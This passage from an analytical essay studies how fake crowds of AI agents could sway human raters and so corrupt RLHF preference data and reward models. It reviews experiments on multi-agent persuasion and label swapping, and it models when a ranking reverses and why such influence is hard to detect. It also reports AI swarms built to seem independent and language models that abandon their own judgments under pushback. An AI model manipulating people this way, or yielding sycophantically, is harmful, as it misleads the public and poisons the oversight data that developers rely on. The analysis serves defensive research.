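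In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss online whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with one, three or five agents, which agreed with them on one question and disagreed on the other. The arguments were the same in every group, but a single agent made all of them in the first group, while the agents took turns in the other two. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of speakers and not from what they said.

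Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after talking to the AI agents. When three agents disagreed with them, they moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view. When one agent disagreed, they moved 0.16 points away from it. Splitting the same case between three agents therefore moved opinions about two thirds of a point further towards the agents' view than having one agent make it. Participants also described feeling pressure to agree and wanting to belong to the group, although they knew they were talking to software.

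The result is not very robust, because each group had only about 30 people and the number of agents made no significant difference on one of the two questions. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants who faced five rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. This was despite the five-agent group being about seven years younger on average, and younger participants were generally easier to influence. But when the agents agreed with participants, those who talked with five moved 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 points for those who talked with three. A fake crowd might do more to harden the views of people who already agree with it than to win over opponents.

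Tsuchiya and Baba also found that five AI advisers added little beyond three, in their case on tasks with a right answer. Their 348 participants used profiles of real people to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want a second date. After an initial prediction, participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and then made a final choice. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, and five brought no further gain.

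Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. If such advisers made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. Three advisers would all be right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and all be wrong 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), so when they agreed, they would be right about 93 per cent of the time. But if all three were really one adviser under different names, they would always agree and still be right only 70 per cent of the time. The advisers in the experiment were between these two extremes, because Tsuchiya and Baba had trained them on the same 500 cases.

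Participants couldn't see how much the AI advisers' mistakes overlapped, and they relied too heavily on panels that largely agreed. As in Asch's experiments, a single dissenter weakened the pressure to conform. Wider disagreement was less useful because it confused people. Making the advisers speak more like humans did not increase conformity on average, although participants still knew the advisers were AIs. A fake crowd's unanimity may therefore matter more than its size. Real commenters who disagree could undo much of the effect of that unanimity, unless the crowd's operator discredits them or drives them away.

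### Questions of fact and questions of value

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, compared factual questions with questions of value. Each of their 127 participants discussed one factual statement and one question of value, such as a choice between policies, in a group chat with three AI agents. Participants reported their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50, and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and again around each of four rounds of chat.

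In one group of participants, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the last, the chat began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual questions, people changed their opinions soonest and most when all three agents opposed them. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger, depending on the round, than when opposition built up gradually. It was smallest when only one agent opposed them. On questions of value, opinions moved less and the groups differed less consistently. The clearest results are for the size of the change in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the agents. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the difference between unanimous and gradual opposition fell just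 short of statistical significance.

Gradual opposition moved opinions more slowly, but people's confidence kept rising as the agents came to agree, and ended well above that of people with a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that watching others change their minds can feel like watching evidence accumulate, even when nobody has added any. Some participants, however, became suspicious when agents switched sides without explanation, and grew more resistant.

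Other participants also resisted when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, or didn't respond to what they had said. They often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the lone dissenter, which seemed more independent. So people considered whether the agents were independent as well as how many agreed, and a well-made swarm is designed to make its agents seem independent.

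The weaker effect on values is somewhat reassuring, because developers rely on preference data mainly for questions without a known correct answer. But many contested questions are partly factual, such as whether a basic income would help the US economy. A rater who comes to think that everyone knows it would help may prefer a different answer without changing her values. A fake crowd could influence preferences mostly through such factual beliefs.

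### Mixed groups of people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as the share of AI agents in a group rises. Groups of 24 played a game in which two randomly paired players described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. They repeated this for 40 rounds with new partners, and human players earned more money for higher scores. There was no correct description, so the group could settle on any description.

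| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

A few agents helped the group agree, mostly by adapting to the way the people already spoke. Agreement weakened when a third or half of the players were agents. It was strong again when 75 per cent were agents, but by then the people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led group listed triangles and squares. The groups with three and eighteen agents had such similar levels of agreement that an observer could hardly have told them apart by that measure alone.

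The agents had no shared plan, and nobody had told them to persuade anyone. Because they ran on the same model, they started out with similar descriptions, and they changed them less from round to round than people did. That was enough to pull the group towards their descriptions. Large numbers of AI accounts could therefore push a discussion in one direction without any common control, because many people use the same few models. This could affect readers in much the same way as synthetic consensus, though it would not be synthetic consensus in the sense used here.

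People in the agent-heavy group also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with few agents did. They used the agents' wording without much liking it, which looks more like going along with the agents than being persuaded by them. The payment scheme encouraged this because players earned more by matching their partners, whatever they thought of the description.

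The exact percentages deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested each share of agents with only one group of 24, and every group described the same shape, so one unusual group could explain the dip in similarity when a third of the group were agents. When they repeated that condition with a less capable model, the dip disappeared and similarity rose to 0.725. Only six people were in the group with 75 per cent agents. Agreeing on a name for a shape is also very different from deciding what one wants.

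### Agents that people know about

Synthetic consensus depends on hiding that the crowd is artificial, and most of these experiments did not hide it. Song and colleagues told participants how many AI agents they would meet, and Tsuchiya and Baba presented their advisers as AIs. Chen and colleagues told participants that any partner might be a person or an AI, but not the proportion of each. Their setup is the closest of the three to reading comments online.

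Hiding the fact that the agents are AI would probably make them more influential. Someone who knows that three agents run on the same software has good reason to count them as one source, but loses that reason if the agents look like three neighbours. When Chen and colleagues questioned players after the game, the players were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, after accounting for how close the description was to their own and to the group's. But players made both judgments about each partner at the same time, and some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the description.

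Other differences could give a hidden crowd less influence than these agents had. Song's participants spent about 24 minutes talking with agents that replied to them directly, while someone skimming a comment thread can ignore most of it. But the experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and models from the Qwen2.5 family, all of which are now well behind the best available. Newer agents should sound less scripted, which would remove one of the reasons Lee and Lee's participants gave for resisting.

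All four teams also measured people's opinions or choices during the session or soon after it. None asked again weeks later, as some older conformity studies did, so their results can't show whether people had adopted a new preference or were only going along for the moment. The older experiment with false up-votes on a news site, which didn't involve AI, may still be the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory on how people respond to approval they don't know is fake.

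### How much happens outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that real influence campaigns change what people want. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments find modest shifts in attitude or none. They describe the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. Researchers could not measure any effect on opinions or turnout.

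Schroeder and colleagues attribute this failure to human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which AI improves on. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why a few users saw most of the content. If those users sought out such accounts because they already agreed with them, more and better content would mainly have given the same people more to read. AI agents could get around this limit by joining communities where undecided people already are. The evidence that agents can do this is much stronger than the evidence that it has changed many people's preferences.

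Counts of bots are a poor guide to their influence. San Diego State University's *Vaping Draws Strong Support From Bots* (2018) describes a study in which more than 70 per cent of the tweets analysed appeared to come from bots, most of them favourable to vaping. But a small number of very active accounts can write most of the tweets on a subject, and many tweets have hardly any readers. The 90,835 flagged responses in the British consultation may likewise have had no readers outside the government department that received them.

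People also mistake some real users for bots. When a report on vaping bots made the news, e-cigarette users flooded the hashtag #NotABot in protest, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping "Bots" Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*. Schroeder and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common, and suggest that some bot operators may welcome being exposed because it makes people distrust everyone else. A rater who overestimates the number of bots makes the opposite mistake to the rater in the basic income example. She treats a real majority as fake and ignores what her neighbours think, so AI crowds influence her answers even though she may never have encountered them.

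The effect of a given level of exposure on preference data depends on how the data are collected. With about 17 people to a prompt, as in OpenAI's study, three or four can change the result. If 1 per cent of potential participants had been exposed to a particular fake crowd, and the company drew participants at random, a group of 17 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including three or more exposed people. If 10 per cent had been exposed, the chance would be about 24 per cent. Most of those people might have answered the same way anyway, so these figures are upper limits on how often exposure would change three or more answers. The risk is higher when participants are not a random sample, for example if a company recruits them in a town whose news site the operator has filled with comments.

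## What a reward model learns from influenced answers

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices without knowing which raters have been reading comments from a fake crowd. If the crowd has changed enough of those choices, the model can reverse the order in which the raters would have ranked two answers on their own. Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry formula shows when this happens.

### Adding exposure to the formula

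In the ordinary formula, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. Let Δ be the gap there would be without any fake crowd, and add a term for the crowd's push:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + βs)

Here s is 1 for a rater who has seen the synthetic consensus and 0 for one who hasn't. β measures how far the consensus moves exposed raters towards A. If β is zero, the consensus has no effect, and if β is negative, it moves them towards B.

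In an invented example, A is the chatbot answer that favours basic income and B is the balanced one. Δ is −0.4, so raters who have never seen the threads prefer B and choose A 40 per cent of the time. If β is 1.2, the gap for exposed raters is +0.8, and they choose A 69 per cent of the time. If half the raters have read the threads, A is chosen 54.6 per cent of the time on average. The reward model has no access to s, so it fits a single gap to all the choices. The gap that matches 54.6 per cent is +0.18, so the model ranks A above B.

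| Raters exposed | Share choosing A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.1% | −0.40 |
| 10% | 43.0% | −0.28 |
| 25% | 47.3% | −0.11 |
| 50% | 54.6% | +0.18 |
| 75% | 61.8% | +0.48 |
| 100% | 69.0% | +0.80 |

A needs another 9.9 percentage points to draw level. Exposing every rater would add 28.9, so the ranking reverses once about 34 per cent of raters have been exposed. Most of those raters would have given the same answer without exposure. If the crowd pushed nobody away from A, only about 10 per cent of all answers have changed at that point.

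Collecting more choices doesn't correct the reversed ranking. With 100 raters, half of them exposed, B would still come out ahead by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With 10,000 raters that would almost never happen, so the company would become more certain of the reversed ranking.

The push in this example is fairly strong, at 29 points. The confederates in the Bern experiment moved students' political answers by about 19 points on average, and a fake crowd with that effect would have to reach about 52 per cent of raters before the ranking reversed. The original gap matters too. If Δ were −2, unexposed raters would choose A only 12 per cent of the time, and a β of 1.2 would raise this to 31 per cent, so the ranking would not reverse even if every rater had read the threads. A crowd can reverse a ranking only if its push is larger than the original gap, so it has most power over questions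 on which people were already closely divided.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply nearly the same model to a different kind of influence. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress, for instance from repeatedly reading about violence or self-harm, may start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. If a fraction f of the choices comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing A by δ, the overall share choosing A rises by f × δ. They present this as a hypothesis and note that nobody has yet measured the effect in real preference data. Nobody has measured β for a fake crowd in such data either.

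The last step of training can also magnify a small shift in the raters' choices. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with. If λ is the strength of that penalty, a change of Δr in the learned gap multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(Δr/λ) once training has reached its ideal end point. In the basic income example, the learned gap changes by 0.58, from −0.40 to +0.18. If λ is 0.2 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, then, considering only these two answers, it would give A 12 per cent of the time after training on uninfluenced choices and 71 per cent of the time after training on influenced ones. A shift of less than 15 percentage points in the raters' choices thus becomes a shift of 59 points in the chatbot's answers. A stronger penalty would make the chatbot's shift smaller, and real training doesn't reach the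 ideal end point exactly.

### Random errors and shared errors

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with a crowd. They misread an answer, get tired or click the wrong button. If these mistakes are equally likely to turn an A into a B or a B into an A, they do much less damage. Suppose every recorded choice has the same chance e of being wrong. A's share then becomes:

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

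where p is the share without errors. If p is 40.1 per cent and e is 20 per cent, A gets 44.1 per cent and the learned gap shrinks from −0.40 to −0.24. Even if 40 per cent of the choices are wrong, A gets only 48 per cent, and B stays ahead. The ranking disappears at 50 per cent, when the record is pure noise, and reverses only beyond that. As long as the error rate is below 50 per cent, a company can make up for random mistakes by collecting more choices.

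A fake crowd can therefore reverse the result in the example by changing 10 per cent of the answers in one direction, while random mistakes in 40 per cent of them cannot. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) derive a related result for raters' tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. In an idealised model with unlimited data, the learned rewards shift in the direction of the raters' bias on each prompt. That bias favours whichever side the user is on, so it can push towards basic income on one prompt and against it on the next. A fake crowd that supports basic income would push towards it on both.

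Some evidence suggests that errors in real preference data are not symmetric. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper did not study fake crowds, but the finding makes it harder to assume that raters' errors will cancel out.

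Shared influence among raters also makes a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, such as people who work for the same vendor. If answers within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but a company that ignores it will be far too confident in its estimate. Raters who all read the same local news site could form such a group.

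In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which hurts the students who need it. Exposure to a fake crowd would also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers, a voting rule known as Borda count. Exposed raters therefore affect the ranking in proportion to their numbers.

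### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Researchers have not yet trained a reward model on the choices of people exposed to synthetic consensus. The closest experiments are in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice, and what happens to a reward model when many of the recorded choices are wrong.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, labelled as their choice, and asked why it was better. Four times per participant, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants did not point out 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

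One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 91 per cent figure makes raters seem more pliable than the rest of Wu's results do. The participant's explanation clearly referred to the answer on the page in only 21 per cent of the swaps. In 34.5 per cent it referred to the answer they had originally chosen, and in another 35.5 per cent it was too vague to tell. Some people may have remembered their choice and not bothered to object. The experiment also doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice, because the swaps took place after the choice and a company's raters don't normally have their choices switched. It does suggest that many raters have fairly weak preferences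 between two unfamiliar answers. Wu cites earlier studies in which people who had accepted a swapped choice between faces, or a reversed answer on politics, were more likely to favour that face or position later.

In a separate experiment, Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were swapped. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6 per cent. The formula for random errors predicts that the gap for a close pair like the one in the basic income example would halve at about 25 per cent. Companies use much larger reward models, which may tolerate more errors.

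Developers often check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, but this measure barely reflected the damage. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, 2.5 points at 20 per cent and 4.5 points at 30 per cent. Yet at 30 per cent, the small model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, although the scores the corrupted model gave them kept rising as the number of answers increased.

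Errors did the most harm on close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small model disagreed with the original on 40 per cent of test pairs, almost as often as when half of all labels were random. Swapping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps led to disagreement on only 23 per cent. This matters for fake crowds because a modest push can also change the majority on close pairs more easily than on others.

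Wu's experiments test choice blindness and label corruption, and neither involves social proof. Nobody told the participants what other people preferred, and the random swaps did not favour any particular view. The experiments probably understate how hard a crowd's influence would be to notice, because Wu could test every model against uncorrupted labels, while a company would normally test its model on more choices from the same raters. In the basic income example, the company's test would favour a reward model that had absorbed the crowd's influence, giving 54.6 per cent to a model that had learned the reversed ranking and 45.4 per cent to one that had kept the original.

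Replacing human raters with AI ones would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu asked language models to compare answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4 per cent. However, a company can keep such remarks out of its prompts much more easily than it can control what human raters read at home.

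### Whether the choices can reveal the influence

A more careful analysis of the same choices might expose a fake crowd even if accuracy scores don't. That depends on identifiability, which is whether two explanations can, in principle, be told apart using the available data. If they can't, more data of the same kind won't help.

A company that sees A win 54.6 per cent of comparisons could be dealing with any of these populations:

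| What happened | Δ | β | Raters exposed | What raters would prefer without the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crowd influenced anyone | +0.18 | none | none | A, narrowly |
| A crowd supporting A reached half the raters | −0.40 | 1.20 | half | B |
| A weaker crowd supporting A reached everyone | −0.40 | 0.58 | all | B |
| A crowd opposing A reached half the raters | +0.50 | −0.62 | half | A, by a wider margin |

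All four cases produce the same record, so a company that corrected for a crowd supporting A could be making a mistake. In the last case, the crowd opposed A, and the correction would add to its influence.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this for anonymous choices between two answers. Such choices show the average preference but not what produces it. An even split could mean that all the raters are undecided and pick at random, that half always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that the raters consider the answers equally good and choose only because the form requires it. Any test that relies on the choices alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of these cases.

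Companies can learn how many people have no preference by letting raters abstain, and how much of the disagreement is stable by asking the same person twice. In the half-exposed population, two different raters would disagree 49.6 per cent of the time, while one rater asked twice would give different answers 45.4 per cent of the time, assuming she doesn't remember her first answer. If nobody had been exposed and all raters had the same slight preference for A, both figures would be 49.6 per cent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that common statistical methods cannot measure differences between raters from anonymous data, but can with pairs of choices by the same person.

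However, a stable difference between raters has many possible causes. Half of them may have read a fake crowd's comments, or half may be on low incomes and have always liked a basic income. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and it detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings in a dataset that combined them. A wide range for an answer about basic income would show that something unrecorded divides the raters, but not what it is.

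Timing could be a better clue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for raters whose choices drift together, especially around a known event. If support for A jumped in one town in the week the comment threads began, the company would have reason to investigate. But it would see a similar jump if good results from a real trial of basic income had just come out.

### The reflection problem

Economists faced a version of this problem long before reward models existed. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) asked whether a researcher who only observes people's behavior can tell if they are following their group. He called this the reflection problem, because comparing individuals with their group's average is like comparing an image with its blurrier reflection.

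Suppose support for basic income in a town runs from 0 to 100, and each resident's support equals a personal starting point plus a fraction of the town's average. If the starting points average 30 and the fraction is one half, average support settles at 60, because 30 plus half of 60 is 60. If the starting points average 60 and residents ignore one another, average support is also 60. A survey that finds average support of 60 therefore fits both a town where residents strongly influence each other and one where they don't influence each other at all.

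More information about the residents may not be enough. Manski describes a researcher who knows each pupil's ability and ethnicity and wants to explain their school results. If the researcher assumes that pupils follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the theory that pupils mirror their group. If the researcher assumes instead that ethnicity alone defines the group, and that ability and ethnicity can both affect results directly, the data will fit the theory that the group has no influence. Someone who doesn't know which group people follow can't find out from their behaviour. An AI company is in this position because it rarely knows whether a rater follows her town, her profession or the readers of a particular website.

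Even a researcher who knows the right groups may be unable to separate their influence from everything else that affects behaviour. Manski (1993), the published version of the paper, concludes that the prospects are best when the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to those that directly affect behaviour. The separation is difficult or impossible if the two sets of characteristics are unrelated or if one completely determines the other.

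A fake crowd is in one respect easier to study than a real group. In a real town, each resident's opinion both affects the average opinion and is affected by it. An operator decides what the fake commenters say, so their opinions need not depend on the residents'. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's result as a need for some outside source of variation in what a person's peers do. An operator who targeted one of two similar towns for an unrelated reason would have supplied that variation by accident. This advantage disappears if the operator picked a town that was already sympathetic or adjusted the comments to suit local opinion. It also weakens once residents persuaded by the crowd begin to influence their neighbours.

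Manski concluded that researchers need experiments, along with people's statements about why they act as they do. Later work on choice blindness makes those statements look like weaker evidence. Wu also recounts a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

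### Watching and intervening

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that watching choices can fail completely and that intervening sometimes works. They model a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds or fails with a fixed probability. The user learns from the results and tends to return to options that seem to do well. An observer sees which options she picks but not the results.

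In the simplest version, the user misperceives results at a fixed rate. For example, she might recognise 75 per cent of successes and mistake 15 per cent of failures for successes. An option that actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time then seems to succeed 51 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4), and she behaves like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 51 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices follow the same pattern over any length of time, so an observer can only guess which one is biased. In simulations, their best classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time.

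They then consider confirmation bias, in which a user who is already confident in an option becomes more likely to see its failures as successes. The observer can detect this bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it and switches, while a user with a strong enough bias stays. When the observer could also control the user's choices during the test, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely in one simulated set-up. When the user was free to switch, it took 27 rounds.

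The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. Suppose the user sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one. She then sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user in the matching world would, so both respond identically however often the observer repeats it. If she does sometimes mistake failures for successes, the two users respond differently to forced failures, but Biechy and colleagues don't establish how well an observer could then tell them apart. They also leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

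Part of this argument carries over to social proof. An AI company likewise sees choices but not the experiences that led to them, and the table of four populations shows that a biased and an unbiased population can make identical choices. Social proof also seems to depend partly on belief, since a rater who follows the crowd because she thinks it is real might stop if she learned it was fake.

Other assumptions do not fit this case. Biechy's users learn from successes and failures, but a rater who compares two answers about basic income never finds out that she was wrong, so the company has nothing it can force to fail. The theorems also assume that the user wants the same thing throughout and only misperceives the world, so they do not cover conversion.

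The closest equivalent to a forced failure would be to tell raters that the commenters were fake and then ask again. Raters who had only been following the crowd should change their answers. Those the crowd had persuaded would keep theirs, but so would those it had never influenced, so the company could not tell these two groups apart. In Edelson and colleagues' experiment, some memories stayed wrong even after people learned the truth about the group. If preferences behave the same way, telling raters the truth would reveal only part of the crowd's influence. Biechy and colleagues warn that the 16 consecutive failures in their own method would severely frustrate real users, make them lose trust or lead them to give up. They also call for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and say that safe tests need low-stakes settings, people's consent and verifiable counter-evidence.

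### What an experiment or an unexposed group would recover

The most direct way to measure β is to randomize who sees the crowd. A company could recruit people who had never read the threads, have a randomly chosen half read them, and then ask everyone to compare the two answers. Random assignment should make the two halves otherwise similar. If 40 per cent of the unexposed half and 69 per cent of the exposed half chose A, these shares would convert to gaps of −0.4 and +0.8, and β would be the difference, 1.2.

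*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the conditions that such a comparison has to meet. The paper applies them to the texts that raters see, but they also apply to a fake crowd. No unrecorded factor may affect both who is exposed and how they answer, and each kind of person must have some chance of being in either group. Random assignment meets both conditions. Ordinary user feedback may meet neither, because people often rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. The paper gives the example of doctors, who ask more technical medical questions than other users and also like more technical answers. Similarly, people who have spent weeks reading about basic income are more likely to ask a chatbot about it, so their share of the ratings on that subject may be far larger than their share of the population.

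Such an experiment needs many more raters than companies usually assign to a prompt. With 100 people in each group, the estimated difference of 29 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The 17 or so people who ranked each prompt in OpenAI's study would be far too few. A company could instead pool many prompts on the same topic, if the crowd had a similar effect on all of them.

Such an experiment would also measure only the exposure that the experimenters arranged, which might be an afternoon of reading rather than six weeks. It would not isolate social proof either, since the threads contain arguments as well as apparent agreement. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) describes a similar limit in studies of real groups. Even when peers are assigned at random, it is hard to separate the effect of what they do from the effect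 of what kind of people they are. To isolate the effect of the number of speakers, an experiment would have to vary only that number, as Song and colleagues did.

If an experiment is impractical, a company could compare exposed raters with people the crowd never reached. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have given similar answers. Suppose 69 per cent of raters choose A in a town with the fake threads and 40 per cent in a town without them. If the operator picked the first town because 55 per cent of its people already favoured A, the crowd added 14 points, not 29. Earlier data from both towns would help. If support had risen from 55 to 69 per cent in the first town and from 38 to 40 per cent in the second, the company could attribute about 12 points to the crowd. It would have to assume that nothing else had affected only one of the towns and that residents of the first had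 not passed the influence on to friends in the second.

### When everyone has been exposed

If every rater has encountered the crowd, s is always 1 and the formula becomes σ(Δ + β). The company can estimate the sum very precisely, but has no way to tell how much of it is Δ and how much is β. If 69 per cent of raters choose A, the sum is 0.8, which could be an original gap of −0.4 plus a push of 1.2, or an original gap of 0.8 and no push.

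Even a randomised experiment could then mislead. If the company had half its raters read more of the threads, that half might choose A 72 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others. The company could conclude that the crowd had little influence, when most of that influence had already reached the comparison group.

Differences in the amount of exposure could help if the company knew how influence builds up. Suppose people who read the threads for one hour a week choose A 55 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.2, and people who read them for two hours choose it 69 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.8. If each hour adds the same amount to the gap, people who read nothing would have a gap of −0.4 and choose A 40 per cent of the time, which is the right answer in this example. But influence can level off, as it did for Asch's students, who conformed about as much to three opponents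 as to fifteen. If the first hour of reading has most of the effect, this calculation would give the wrong share for people who read nothing. It would also be wrong if people read more because they already liked the idea.

The safest source would be a record of what similar people preferred before the campaign began. Such a record gets less useful with time, because people also change their minds for ordinary reasons, and there won't be one for questions nobody had asked before the campaign.

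### What remains open once the push is known

If a company managed to measure both Δ and β, it would know that its raters choose B without the crowd and A with it. It would still have to decide which choice to treat as their preference, and an older result explains why it couldn't decide this by observing more of their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer explains that behaviour by what the person wants and how they turn wants into actions. If the observer can assume any way of turning wants into actions, any set of wants fits the behaviour. A rater who picks A might want A and act sensibly, or she might equally want B and reliably act against her own wishes.

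Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer. The theory that she reliably acts against her wishes is about as simple as the theory that she acts on them, since it only reverses both her wishes and how she acts on them. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as the theory that she wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. A realistic account of human biases is much more complicated than these.

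They did not conclude that inferring what people want is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. In one experiment the paper mentions, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. Hardly anyone would call those digits a reason to pay more, so their effect is easy to treat as an error. But many people would consider the agreement of two hundred neighbours a good reason to think again about basic income, at least if the neighbours were real.

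## Which influenced preferences should count

Suppose the company has established that the rater was converted, so that she sincerely favours basic income but would not have favoured it without the operator's invented neighbours. The company still has to decide whether her preference should count. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases, usually involving poverty, marriage or advertising, and they disagree about how much the origin of a preference matters.

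Most accounts of which influenced preferences should count treat the question as one about autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, being autonomous means governing oneself, guided by considerations that are not simply imposed from outside. Whether the operator wronged the rater by manufacturing social proof is a separate question from whether the resulting preference should count. Parents who bully a child into learning the piano do something wrong, but if she grows up to love playing, their behaviour is no reason for her to stop.

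### Sour grapes and low expectations

In a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing, by adjusting what they want to what they think they can get. If all that matters is giving people what they want, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him. Elster thought this was wrong, because the fox lost interest only when he believed he couldn't have the grapes.

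Elster had no such objection to people who deliberately learn to want what is possible. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster defined autonomy only as what remains after removing preferences with bad origins, so he couldn't use it to explain why those origins are bad.

The rater's case is only partly like the fox's, since the operator took no option away from her and only changed how popular one looked. The two cases are most alike if the threads convinced her that basic income was inevitable and she came to accept it. Even then, unlike the fox, she would have adapted to a limit that didn't exist.

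The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who expect little because they have always had little. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. She eventually left and helped other women report violence to the police. In a 2001 article of the same name, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". She proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, whatever they want. The idea of capabilities comes from Sen. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum explains that he wanted to judge a country's quality of life by what people can actually do and be.

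Such a list excludes preferences based on their content. It would exclude a preference for denying women the vote, whether a real or fake crowd had encouraged it. People can reasonably disagree about basic income, so the rater's preference would pass, and so would the opposite preference if the operator had campaigned for that. Deciding which preferences to exclude also invites the charge of paternalism, which a critic makes against Sen in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as paternalist*.

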